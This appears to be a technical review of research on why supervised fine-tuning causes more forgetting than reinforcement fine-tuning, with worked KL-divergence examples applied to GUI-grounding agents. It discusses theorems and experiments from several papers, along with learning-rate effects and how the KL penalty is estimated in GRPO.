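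SFT matched or beat RL on these tests when the training data had varied prompts and the answers included worked-out reasoning. That reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with RL on the same task, so SFT was partly copying behaviour learned through RL. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) likewise reports that SFT can generalise as well as RL, given a suitable data source and enough data.

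A similar test could score SeeClick's clicks by the conventions of its mobile training data to show how much of its collapse on the device stream was due to format.

### How fitting style can change the answer

Incidental features can cause errors by making the model ignore an instruction. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that such features can also disturb decisions the model used to get right, even if every demonstration is correct.

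In their simplified model, each input is a vector $x$, and the correct answer is "yes" if $x$ lies on one side of a fixed boundary and "no" otherwise. Each answer has $M$ tokens that express it, just as "4" and "four" express the same number. A token's score is a weighted sum of the input's features. All tasks share the same boundary, but they differ in their average input $\mu_t$ and in the wording their teacher prefers. SFT trains on the teacher's token, while RFT gives a reward of 1 for any token with the right meaning.

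Liang and colleagues split the weights into an average for each answer, which carries the meaning, and each token's deviation from that average, which carries the style. For the same model and input, SFT and RFT move the difference between the two averages in the same direction. RFT's step equals SFT's step multiplied by the probability that the model already gives the right answer.

The style part behaves differently. If the model starts without a preference between wordings, RFT never creates one. The expected SFT step adds the following to a token's weights, at right angles to the direction that determines the correct answer:

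$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho_{t}(a)-\frac{1}{M}\right)\mu_t$$

Here $\rho_t(a)$ is how often the teacher uses token $a$ when expressing that answer. If the teacher favours a wording, SFT associates that wording with $\mu_t$, which is what the new task's inputs have in common.

Style fitting can change the answer because the model outputs the single token with the highest score. Suppose that on some old input, both wordings of "yes" score 1.0 and both wordings of "no" score 0.8. If style fitting raises one wording of "no" by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, the average for "no" is still 0.8, but its best wording now scores 1.3, so the model answers "no".

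In their main theorem, Liang and colleagues consider a model that solves the old task perfectly and has no preference between wordings. They assume that the new task's average input isn't zero and that the teacher's favourite wording is more dominant for one answer than for the other. They prove that, with exact average updates, the model makes errors on both tasks for at least a limited period of training under SFT, but makes none under RFT. Old inputs are more at risk when they resemble the new task's average input.

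Another simulation covered eight tasks in a row. With updates averaged over 10,000 inputs, SFT forgot at every learning rate tested, from 0.0001 to 0.5, while RFT forgot nothing. With only 25 training inputs per task, RFT also made mistakes, though fewer than SFT at every rate. The gap in the averaged runs disappeared when the teachers used all wordings equally often.

The damage in this model is temporary. If SFT continues with small enough steps, errors on both tasks fall to zero because the tasks never require conflicting answers. The theorem doesn't cover cases where they do, such as when a redesign moves a button. Unlike this model, real agents also produce many tokens and start out favoring some outputs over others.

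Some rewards for computer-use agents also depend on style. GUI-G2's graded reward, for example, gives higher scores to clicks nearer the centre of an element. But this criterion stays the same across datasets, whereas annotators' habits may not.

### When the loss appears, and what later RL restores

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card game and tested the model at many points during SFT. OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The Llama model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the new card values peaked at about 17.5% at checkpoint 140, then declined up to the final checkpoint, 1,100. Accuracy under the training rule improved throughout, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the decline. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy under the new card values peaked at checkpoint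 120 of 800.

RL after SFT recovered part of the lost performance but rarely beat the peak reached early in SFT. Some of RL's advantage in the original study may therefore come from comparing it with SFT that ran too long. In the Llama runs, RL helped only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. Outside that range, the rewards were too uniform to guide training.

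These scores are noisy. The test has 234 problems, so a score near 15% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. GRPO raised Qwen's accuracy under the new rule from 14.1% to 19.7% when it started at checkpoint 800, and lowered it from 18.0% to 8.6% when it started at checkpoint 1,300. The general pattern is more reliable than either change.

In the card game, the model lost a skill that SFT had brought out shortly before. A second experiment is closer to forgetting in the usual sense. Jin and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with SFT on Open-R1, a set of worked solutions to reasoning problems, and then with RL on mathematics, using DAPO, a relative of GRPO. They tested the models on six other benchmarks, including instruction following, safety and general knowledge. The 7B model's average fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and recovered to 54.6 after RL, while the 3B model's fell from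 46.4 to 42.0 and recovered to 43.6. Both models scored highest before any fine-tuning, so their scores did not peak early in SFT as they had in the card game.

Qwen2.5-7B also lost earlier abilities when GRPO was applied directly, without SFT first. After 400 steps, its safety score had fallen from 74.5 to 6.5, and its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had fallen from 33.9 to 15.2.

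Jin and colleagues also tried to trace the loss to changes in the weights. Each weight matrix can be split into directions (singular vectors) and their strengths (singular values). SFT barely changed the strengths, and resetting them made almost no difference. Resetting the directions in the first ten and last five layers restored some of Llama's lost ability, though Qwen responded much less. A version of SFT that protects the leading directions scored 11.5% under the new rule at checkpoint 800, compared with 6.0% for ordinary SFT, and did slightly better under the training rule. The advantage was smaller at most other checkpoints and absent at checkpoint 1,100.

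### How much better tuning helps

Ordinary SFT can greatly reduce a model's general capabilities, with scores falling by 33.2 points on average in the experiments of *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that much of this loss is avoidable.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools and tested it on nine kinds of earlier ability, such as coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the earlier abilities. The researchers also revisited a published comparison in which Llama-3.1-8B forgot far more after SFT than after GRPO. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

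Most of their experiments compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which learns from the model's own answers but doesn't use a reward. They chose the settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities. The results, in percentage points, were:

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: earlier abilities lost | SDFT: gain | SDFT: earlier abilities lost |
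|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Tuning removes much of SFT's disadvantage, but not on every task. SFT is competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use but clearly worse on the bar exam, where SFT gains 7.3 points and SDFT gains 18.5 if developers accept a loss of at most three points. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates.

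Choosing training settings this way requires testing the old abilities, because Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the distance the parameters had moved predicted severe forgetting. They did find ways to search with less computation. Three of the nine ability tests led to the same choice of settings as the full set, and a guided search needed four training runs instead of 21, although its choice was 2.7 points worse on the bar exam.

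It is less clear why smaller steps help. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that low learning rates implicitly favour solutions that preserve the base model's features. But a low rate doesn't always prevent forgetting. Jin and colleagues used $10^{-6}$, the same rate *CGL* used for GRPO, and still saw the decline in the card game. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), the lowest rate avoided severe forgetting but also kept the model from learning the task. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) finds that a method that limits how far the model's outputs drift preserves more general ability than low-rate SFT, with similar performance on the new task.

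Another remedy is to weight each token's loss by the probability the model already gives it. This would shrink the push on the correct token from $1-\pi$ to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is tiny for unlikely tokens. Several researchers have proposed similar reweighted or clipped versions of the SFT loss. These methods slow the learning of unlikely tokens, which may be exactly the ones a new interface requires. Joshi and colleagues caution that such methods need to be compared with SFT tuned for retention, and some of the earlier studies chose learning rates by new-task performance alone.

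None of these tuning studies used computer-use agents, and the evidence for those agents concerns replay. In *CGL*, replaying 5% of old data reduced forgetting by 46% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The reduction was similar in the other two training orders, but only 31% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Replay didn't hinder new learning, since accuracy on the last category rose from 80.4% to 82.1%.

Even with replay, SFT forgot about five times as much as GRPO. But the replay run kept SFT's higher learning rate, and *CGL* doesn't include one at a lower rate.

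## Why learning from its own answers keeps a model near its starting point

RFT often forgets less than SFT, even without a KL penalty. The leading explanation is that RFT can only reinforce answers the model already sometimes gives. When a new task has many good solutions, this limit favours one close to the model's old behaviour, whereas SFT trains the model toward whichever solution the demonstrations contain.

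### Reinforcement without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation.

RFT trained the language models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL penalty. It trained the robot model with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights each sampled attempt by its reward. Most of the SFT demonstrations came from other models. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions, GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the robot model RT-1 supplied successful pick-ups.

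Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They used six benchmarks, including coding, general knowledge and instruction following, to measure what the language models had lost. They tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

As accuracy on the new task rose, earlier abilities barely changed with RFT but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses in earlier abilities. On chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some earlier abilities at moderate new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as they approached their best scores. In the chemistry task, SFT showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, although the larger models started from higher scores.

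These runs avoid one weakness of *CGL*, which gave SFT a learning rate ten times GRPO's. In these runs, the language models' learning rates ranged from $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ for RFT. But no SFT run used a rate below $10^{-5}$.

### Does drift on the new task predict forgetting?

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built ParityMNIST, a task small enough for about 500 runs per method. A network labels pictures of handwritten digits, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so "2" is an acceptable answer for a picture of an 8. They first trained a small network jointly on ParityMNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and then on ParityMNIST alone. They measured forgetting as the drop in the network's accuracy on the clothing pictures.

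They then fitted curves that predict forgetting from various measures of how far the network had moved. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a curve accounts for:

| Setting | Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ParityMNIST | KL(base‖new) | 0.96 |
| ParityMNIST | KL(new‖base) | 0.93 |
| ParityMNIST | total variation, another distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| ParityMNIST | size of the change in weights, three versions | 0.34 to 0.58 |
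| ParityMNIST | change in internal activations, two versions | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Language models | KL(base‖new), estimated | 0.71 |
| Robot | none reported | – |

The often-quoted 0.96 comes from the toy task. All the KL figures use inputs from the new task, so developers could estimate forgetting without keeping any old data.

A further experiment comes closer than the correlation to showing that drift causes forgetting. For each picture, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which distribution over correct labels was closest to the base model's output, and drew SFT labels from it. A model trained on these labels forgot less than one trained with RFT. The loss function was the same as in ordinary SFT, so the improvement must come from the choice among equally correct labels.

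The evidence from larger models is more mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL(base‖new) and forgetting (a linear R² of about 0.27). GRPO had both the smallest drift and the least forgetting, but drift didn't reliably rank the versions of SFT. For example, when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general-knowledge questions, one version drifted by 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while another drifted further, by 48.4, but lost only 28.9. *GFT* (2026) reports a similar link between drift and forgetting in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, where SFT drifted furthest and forgot most.

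*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found correlations ranging from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the training data and the ability tested. Each correlation came from only six runs, so it would need to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different distance measure. It found that two models had drifted almost equally far, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

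Drift on new inputs can only be used to estimate drift on old ones if the two are related. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this point about KL penalties. An agent's drift on web pages might be a poor guide to what it has lost on phones, so testing it on phones is still safer.

### The nearest correct solution

Suppose three buttons appear on a screen and the base model picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B both do the job, and C doesn't. There are many ways to become perfectly accurate:

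| Solution | A | B | C | KL(new‖base), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop C and rescale the rest | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Always choose A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always choose B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the demonstrations always use B, SFT moves the model toward the last row, even though the first row is equally accurate and much closer to the base model.

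A short identity explains the differences. Let $p$ be the base model's distribution, $S$ the set of correct answers and $q$ any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=-\ln p(S)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the model must move to stop giving wrong answers. Here it is $-\ln 0.8=0.22$, and it is the same for every perfect solution. The second term measures how much the model's preferences among right answers change. It is zero if the model drops C and rescales the remaining probabilities, and 0.98 if it always chooses B.

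In the other order, KL(base‖new) is infinite for all three solutions, because each gives zero probability to a button the base model sometimes picked. Real models never reach exactly zero. If C keeps a probability of 0.01, rescaling the probabilities of A and B gives a KL(base‖new) of 0.43, while probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 for A, B and C give 2.20. So the same solution is closer in both orders.

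Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RFT settles on a model $q^{*}$ for which

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^{*}\,\|\,p)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{M}\cap\mathcal{C}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $p$ is again the starting model, $\mathcal{M}$ contains every distribution the model can represent and $\mathcal{C}$ every distribution that always earns the reward. In words, RFT finds the perfect solution closest to where it started, with no penalty to hold it there. This result uses the order with the new model in front, whereas the best predictor of forgetting in ParityMNIST has the base model in front.

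The proof treats RFT as two repeated steps. The first discards the current model's wrong answers and rescales the rest, which by the identity above gives the nearest perfect distribution. The second fits the model to that distribution as closely as possible. Known results on alternating projections show that repeating these steps leads to the nearest perfect solution overall. A model that can represent any distribution reaches that solution in the first round.

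The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and an exponential family of models, in which probabilities depend on the parameters in a simple way. It also assumes that the family contains a perfect solution and that every model in it gives every answer some probability. Taken literally, the last two assumptions conflict whenever wrong answers exist, so the result can hold only as a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form such a family.

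Another gap is that real RFT samples again after each small gradient step instead of fully fitting the model each time. In the example, the average reward is 0.8, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.2 before any scaling. Multiplying that by each button's probability gives an expected push of 0.10 for A but only 0.06 for B, so A's lead over B grows. If training adjusts the scores directly in tiny steps until C's probability falls to 0.01, the model ends near (0.78, 0.21, 0.01).

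That result has a KL(new‖base) of 0.24, while the minimum for any model that gives C a probability of 0.01 is 0.18. RFT gets close to the nearest solution but tends to exaggerate the model's existing preferences. This fits Liang and colleagues' theory, in which RFT leaves equally likely wordings equally likely.

The theorem concerns only the new task. It doesn't show that a model that stays close to its old behaviour on one screen will behave as before on another, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism connecting the two.

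### How much freedom a click leaves

Most instructions to a computer-use agent have only one correct element, so there is rarely a choice like the one between A and B. But the agent can click in many places inside that element. The settings icon from earlier is 40 by 40 pixels, so it has about 1,600 acceptable click positions. If only the centre of a predicted box matters, boxes of many sizes are acceptable too.

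This freedom can account for most of the drift under SFT. Suppose the base model hits the icon 80% of the time, with those hits spread evenly over ten positions, and the demonstrations always use the same one of the ten. Copying them adds 0.22 nats of drift by eliminating the misses and another $\ln 10=2.30$ by eliminating the other nine positions. More than 90% of the drift here comes from a choice of pixel that makes no difference to the user.

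After a redesign, even the nearest solution can be far from the base model. If the button has moved and the base model gives its new position a probability of only 1%, any policy that always clicks the button has a KL divergence from the base model of at least $-\ln 0.01=4.6$ nats. Keeping the base model's relative preferences among points inside the button can't reduce the divergence below that. The bias toward nearby solutions should therefore help most on screens where the agent is already often right, and least where the old answer has become wrong.

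The reward also determines how much choice the model has among correct answers. A reward of 1 for any click inside the icon gives all those positions the same score, as the theorem requires. With enough training, GUI-G2's centre-weighted reward favours the same click wherever the model started. Rewards for matching the true box similarly restrict the choice of box size.

KL divergence can also exaggerate how much a change matters on the screen. Shifting a click by three pixels gives the same KL as shifting it to the opposite corner if the probabilities are the same. A low KL is therefore good evidence that grounding has changed little on those screens, but a high KL doesn't show that the agent has started clicking the wrong things.

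Agents that write out their reasoning before clicking can vary their output much more, because many different explanations lead to the same click. SFT on someone else's explanations can pull such an agent far from its usual wording, even if it would already have clicked correctly.

### Fresh answers or negative feedback

GRPO also pushes down the probability of wrong answers, which might be what protects old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task by adding two training methods:

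| | Learns only from right answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Supplied answers | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO compares each supplied correct answer with a wrong one from another model. 1–0 Reinforce had about the same trade-off as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Negative feedback therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for limiting forgetting, at least on this task.

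Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a game in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety benchmarks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers used for SFT.

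They also tried plain REINFORCE, which doesn't compare each answer with the rest of a group. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains on the new task and average losses on other tasks were, in percentage points:

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | REINFORCE: gain | REINFORCE: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
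| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage estimate mainly improves learning, while training on the model's own answers prevents forgetting. The Countdown row supports this only weakly, because REINFORCE learned so little there that it had less opportunity to forget. In the instruction-following row, GRPO and REINFORCE learned about equally well but REINFORCE lost more than twice as much, so the advantage estimate may also have reduced forgetting somewhat. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs.

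They then tested how recent the model's own answers need to be to limit forgetting. Self-SFT samples five answers per prompt from the starting model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them for two epochs (passes through the data). Iterative-SFT does the same but samples new answers from the current model at the start of every epoch. Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. Iterative-SFT roughly matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on the new task, with mild or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

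Self-SFT's failure is surprising because keeping the starting model's correct answers is the "drop C and rescale" solution. One probable reason is that five samples represent the model's range of long answers very poorly. Repeated training on them pulls the model toward their particular wordings. When samples are fresh, updates toward different correct answers cancel out on average once all the model's answers are correct. Updates on a fixed set don't cancel out, so training keeps changing the model even after that point.

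Iterative-SFT is attractive to a developer because it generates answers once per epoch, while GRPO generates them throughout training. But Iterative-SFT still needs a way to check which answers are correct.

### Why RFT doesn't collapse onto the new task

RFT resists forgetting, which conflicts with a common intuition about KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(data‖model), which heavily penalises a model for missing any kind of answer in the data. RFT with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(model‖target), where the target is the best possible policy under that penalty. Minimising KL in this direction allows a model to concentrate on a few good answers and ignore others, so one might expect RFT to lose old skills more readily than SFT.

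Chen and colleagues studied this with two bell curves, one representing the old skill and the other the new. They trained a model until its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9. When the model was itself a single curve, it had to move away from the old curve to reach the new one. Its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RFT, so SFT caused slightly less forgetting.

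The result reversed when the model had two curves, one already on the old skill and one spare. SFT trained only on samples from the new skill, so it shifted weight from the old curve to the spare one, and the overlap with the old skill fell by 0.12. RFT moved the spare curve toward the new skill and left the old one almost intact. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble this case because they already have many separate skills.

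The simulation has its own limits. In the two-curve comparison, SFT used a learning rate 15 times RFT's, although SFT failed to learn the new skill at RFT's rate. RFT also began to forget when the new skill was further from the spare curve.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a version of the two-curve result. Let $w$ be the share of the model's probability on the old skill. If the two skills' answers don't overlap at all, the SFT loss on new data contains the term

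$$\ln\frac{1}{1-w}$$

This loss falls from 1.39 when the old skill's share is $w=0.75$ to zero at $w=0$, so SFT gives up the old skill completely, even if the model already knows both skills perfectly. If old examples make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data, the best share becomes $w=\lambda$. In the paper's analysis of RFT, the model instead returns to the correct share, and the old skill's curve moves very little if the skills are far apart.

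However, their RFT target explicitly contains the old skill, while their SFT data don't. The proof therefore compares two different goals as well as two orders of KL divergence. Both models also leave out prompts. A real agent responds to phone screens and web pages separately, so raising the probability of the right answer for a web page doesn't automatically lower the probabilities of the phone answers. The bell curves better represent two ways of responding to the same screen.

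### Supervised training on RFT's rollouts

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, ran an experiment much closer to grounding. They taught Qwen2.5-VL models to solve jigsaw puzzles, in which the model sees nine shuffled pieces of a photograph and lists their correct order. The base models solved none of the puzzles. After the training, the researchers tested whether the models could still locate objects from written descriptions on RefCOCO, a benchmark of ordinary photographs.

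SFT used one of three sets of answers: bare solutions, solutions with reasoning by GPT-4o, or correct rollouts from the model that GRPO had already trained. Accuracy in percent was:

| Training | Jigsaw, 3B | RefCOCO, 3B | Jigsaw, 7B | RefCOCO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.8 | 0 | 90.0 |
| GRPO | 66 | 88.4 | 75 | 89.4 |
| SFT on bare solutions | 53 | 6.1 | 80 | 32.9 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 70 | 74.2 | 78 | 52.5 |
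| SFT on GRPO rollouts | 70 | 84.6 | 81 | 81.4 |

The models in the last two rows were trained with the same loss and learning rate and learned the puzzle about equally well, yet the one trained with SFT on the rollouts lost far less grounding. GRPO's remaining lead is harder to interpret because the GRPO run also used a KL penalty and a learning rate ten times lower.

The collapse to 6.1% probably overstates the loss of grounding. Bare jigsaw solutions are lists of numbers, and the model often began answering RefCOCO questions with a list of numbers instead of its earlier labelled box format. A similar change in format could explain part of SeeClick's collapse on the device stream.

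Zhang and colleagues attribute the rollouts' advantage to their lower perplexity, meaning the base model already assigned their wording a higher probability. They connect this to the symmetry of training effects. To a first approximation, if learning answer X makes answer Y more likely, learning Y makes X more likely by the same amount. So if earlier training made a rollout likely, training on that rollout should reinforce the earlier knowledge. This is plausible, but a rollout might be likely for reasons unrelated to grounding.

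Such data doesn't require a long RFT run. Zhang and colleagues stopped GRPO after 5,472 of its 27,360 steps, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and attached the correct solutions to its reasoning. SFT on these examples worked about as well as SFT on the later rollouts, for both the new task and the old ones. Since the model had usually reached a wrong solution, its reasoning can rarely have led to the correct one. Wording familiar to the model seems to have mattered more than the quality of the reasoning.

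The pattern also appeared in text-only mathematics. SFT on GRPO rollouts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the new test from 32.1% to 53.4%, while its instruction-following score slipped from 80.6% to 80.0%. SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning raised the new test score to only 45.0% and lowered instruction following to 64.4%.

Training a model on text in its own words doesn't always limit forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, models rephrased synthetic news articles before training on them. Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score still fell from 80.7% to 63.9%, slightly below the 65.8% it scored after training on the original articles. The articles described changes to facts the model had already learned. Rephrasing altered their style but not the new content, which may have remained just as improbable under the model.

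### The learning rate again

More recent work challenges the idea that training on a model's own answers is the main protection against forgetting. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each token. They compared training on text written by the student with training on text written by the teacher, keeping the rest of the training the same. They also varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence.

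In the main experiments, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning from 8-billion-parameter teachers. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, its average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5\times10^{-5}$, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text made much less difference, and in a finer sweep on Countdown, training on the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting. Training on its own text helped the student generalise to harder versions of Countdown.

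This is strong evidence that sampling from the current model doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. It is weaker evidence against RL's Razor, because in distillation the student has to match the same teacher whichever model writes the text. The student has no reward that leaves it free to choose among correct solutions, so RL's Razor wouldn't predict much difference in forgetting. Still, forgetting varied greatly with the learning rate even when the goal was the same, which a theory based only on the final target can't explain.

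Joshi and colleagues challenge one of the central comparisons. They revisited the general-knowledge run in which Chen and colleagues found a loss of 38.5 points, and nearly eliminated SFT's forgetting by using better settings. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT, but it failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues also made the batches smaller, which allows more updates per epoch.

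Their results also held when they trained a model on two tasks in sequence, chemistry and then tool use. SFT with aggressive settings in the second stage badly damaged the chemistry skill. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches there, SFT preserved both chemistry and general abilities about as well as self-distillation. Most of the forgetting in their experiments affected tasks where the model has to write out an answer, such as coding and mathematics, while multiple-choice scores were more stable. Grounding agents also have to write out coordinates in a fixed format, so they may be vulnerable to the same kind of forgetting.

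I think the evidence best supports the claim that training on a model's own recent answers makes low forgetting easier to achieve across a range of settings, and that it helps most when the alternative is demonstrations in an unfamiliar style. Carefully tuned SFT can sometimes match this, so I think "SFT forgets and RFT doesn't" is too broad.

Forgetting also depends on other parts of the training setup. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studied robot models that learned a sequence of tasks through RFT and forgot little. Replacing RFT with SFT caused heavy forgetting, but the low forgetting under RFT also depended on starting from a large pretrained model and using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

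## What the KL penalty toward a reference model adds

Shenfeld and colleagues found that RFT can preserve earlier abilities without a KL penalty, but the main studies of RFT on changing interfaces all use one. Removing the penalty tends to make training unstable, while the effect on forgetting is smaller and harder to measure. Adding the penalty to SFT seems to make a much larger difference.

### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

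An exact KL divergence between two models would require a sum over every answer they could write. Training code instead estimates it from the tokens in the current rollouts. For each sampled token, let $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the probability the reference model gives that token, divided by the probability the current model gives it. The estimator that Shao and colleagues chose for GRPO, often called k3, is

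$$k_3=u-\ln u-1$$

The term $u - 1 - \ln u$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. For tokens sampled from the current model, $u$ averages to 1, because multiplying each ratio by $\pi_\theta$ and summing gives the sum of the reference model's probabilities. The $u - 1$ part therefore averages to zero, and the whole term averages to the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Using $-\ln u$ alone would give the same average, but it is negative for any token to which the reference model gives the higher probability, and it is usually noisier.

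In the earlier example, the reference model opened the settings through the gear icon or the menu entry with equal probability, and fine-tuning raised the gear to 0.99:

| Sampled answer | New model | Reference model | $u$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gear icon | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.19 |
| Menu entry | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 | 45.09 |

Weighting the two values by the new model's probabilities gives 0.64, the same divergence as before. But 71% of it comes from the menu entry, which the new model almost never picks. With four rollouts per prompt, about 96% of groups contain no menu click, and for those groups the estimate is 0.19. The estimate is right on average, but an answer the model has almost stopped giving affects it only through rare, very large values.

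GRPO usually also averages the KL penalty over all the tokens in an answer. If an agent writes 200 tokens of reasoning followed by eight tokens of coordinates, the coordinates are less than 4% of the tokens, so the penalty mostly measures changes in the wording of the reasoning.

### What a weight of 0.04 can hold back

Liu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues use a weight of $\beta=0.04$, while *CGL* uses 0.01. If training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty with the new model in front, the best possible policy is

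$$\pi^{*}(a)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

When the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.04, full training multiplies the odds of an answer that earns one more point of reward by $e^{25}$, about 70 billion. When $\beta$ is 0.01, the factor is $e^{100}$. A fully trained model would therefore give almost no wrong answers, even if the reference model strongly preferred them, so penalties this small don't stop an agent from learning a new layout.

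Even a small KL penalty affects the choice among answers with equal rewards, because the best policy keeps the reference model's exact proportions among those answers. This is the "drop C and rescale" solution from the three-button example. RFT without a penalty got close to that solution but exaggerated the model's existing preferences, which a small penalty would correct.

With a graded reward, the penalty's weight matters more. Suppose one click earns 0.1 more than another because it is nearer the centre of a button. At $\beta=0.04$, that difference multiplies the odds of the better click by 12, so the reference model's probabilities still matter, but at $\beta=0.01$ it multiplies them by 22,000. These figures are only a guide, since GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and real training stops well before the optimum.

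### The order of the two models

*CGL* and Lin and colleagues put the new model first in the KL penalty, which is the standard order, while Liu and colleagues put the reference model first. Suppose a redesign has moved a button. The reference model clicks the old position 99% of the time and the new one 1% of the time, and only the new position earns a reward of 1. With $\beta=0.04$ and the new model first, the best policy almost never clicks the old position. With the reference model first, it still clicks there about 4% of the time, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability of any of the reference model's answers approaches zero. These misses occur only if the agent samples its actions rather than always taking the most likely one. Putting the reference model first gives more protection to rarely used skills, but it also preserves outdated ones.

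However, the order in the formula may differ from what the code does. GRPO implementations commonly calculate k3 on the sampled tokens and differentiate it directly. For tokens from the current model, the average gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k_3\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-u)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

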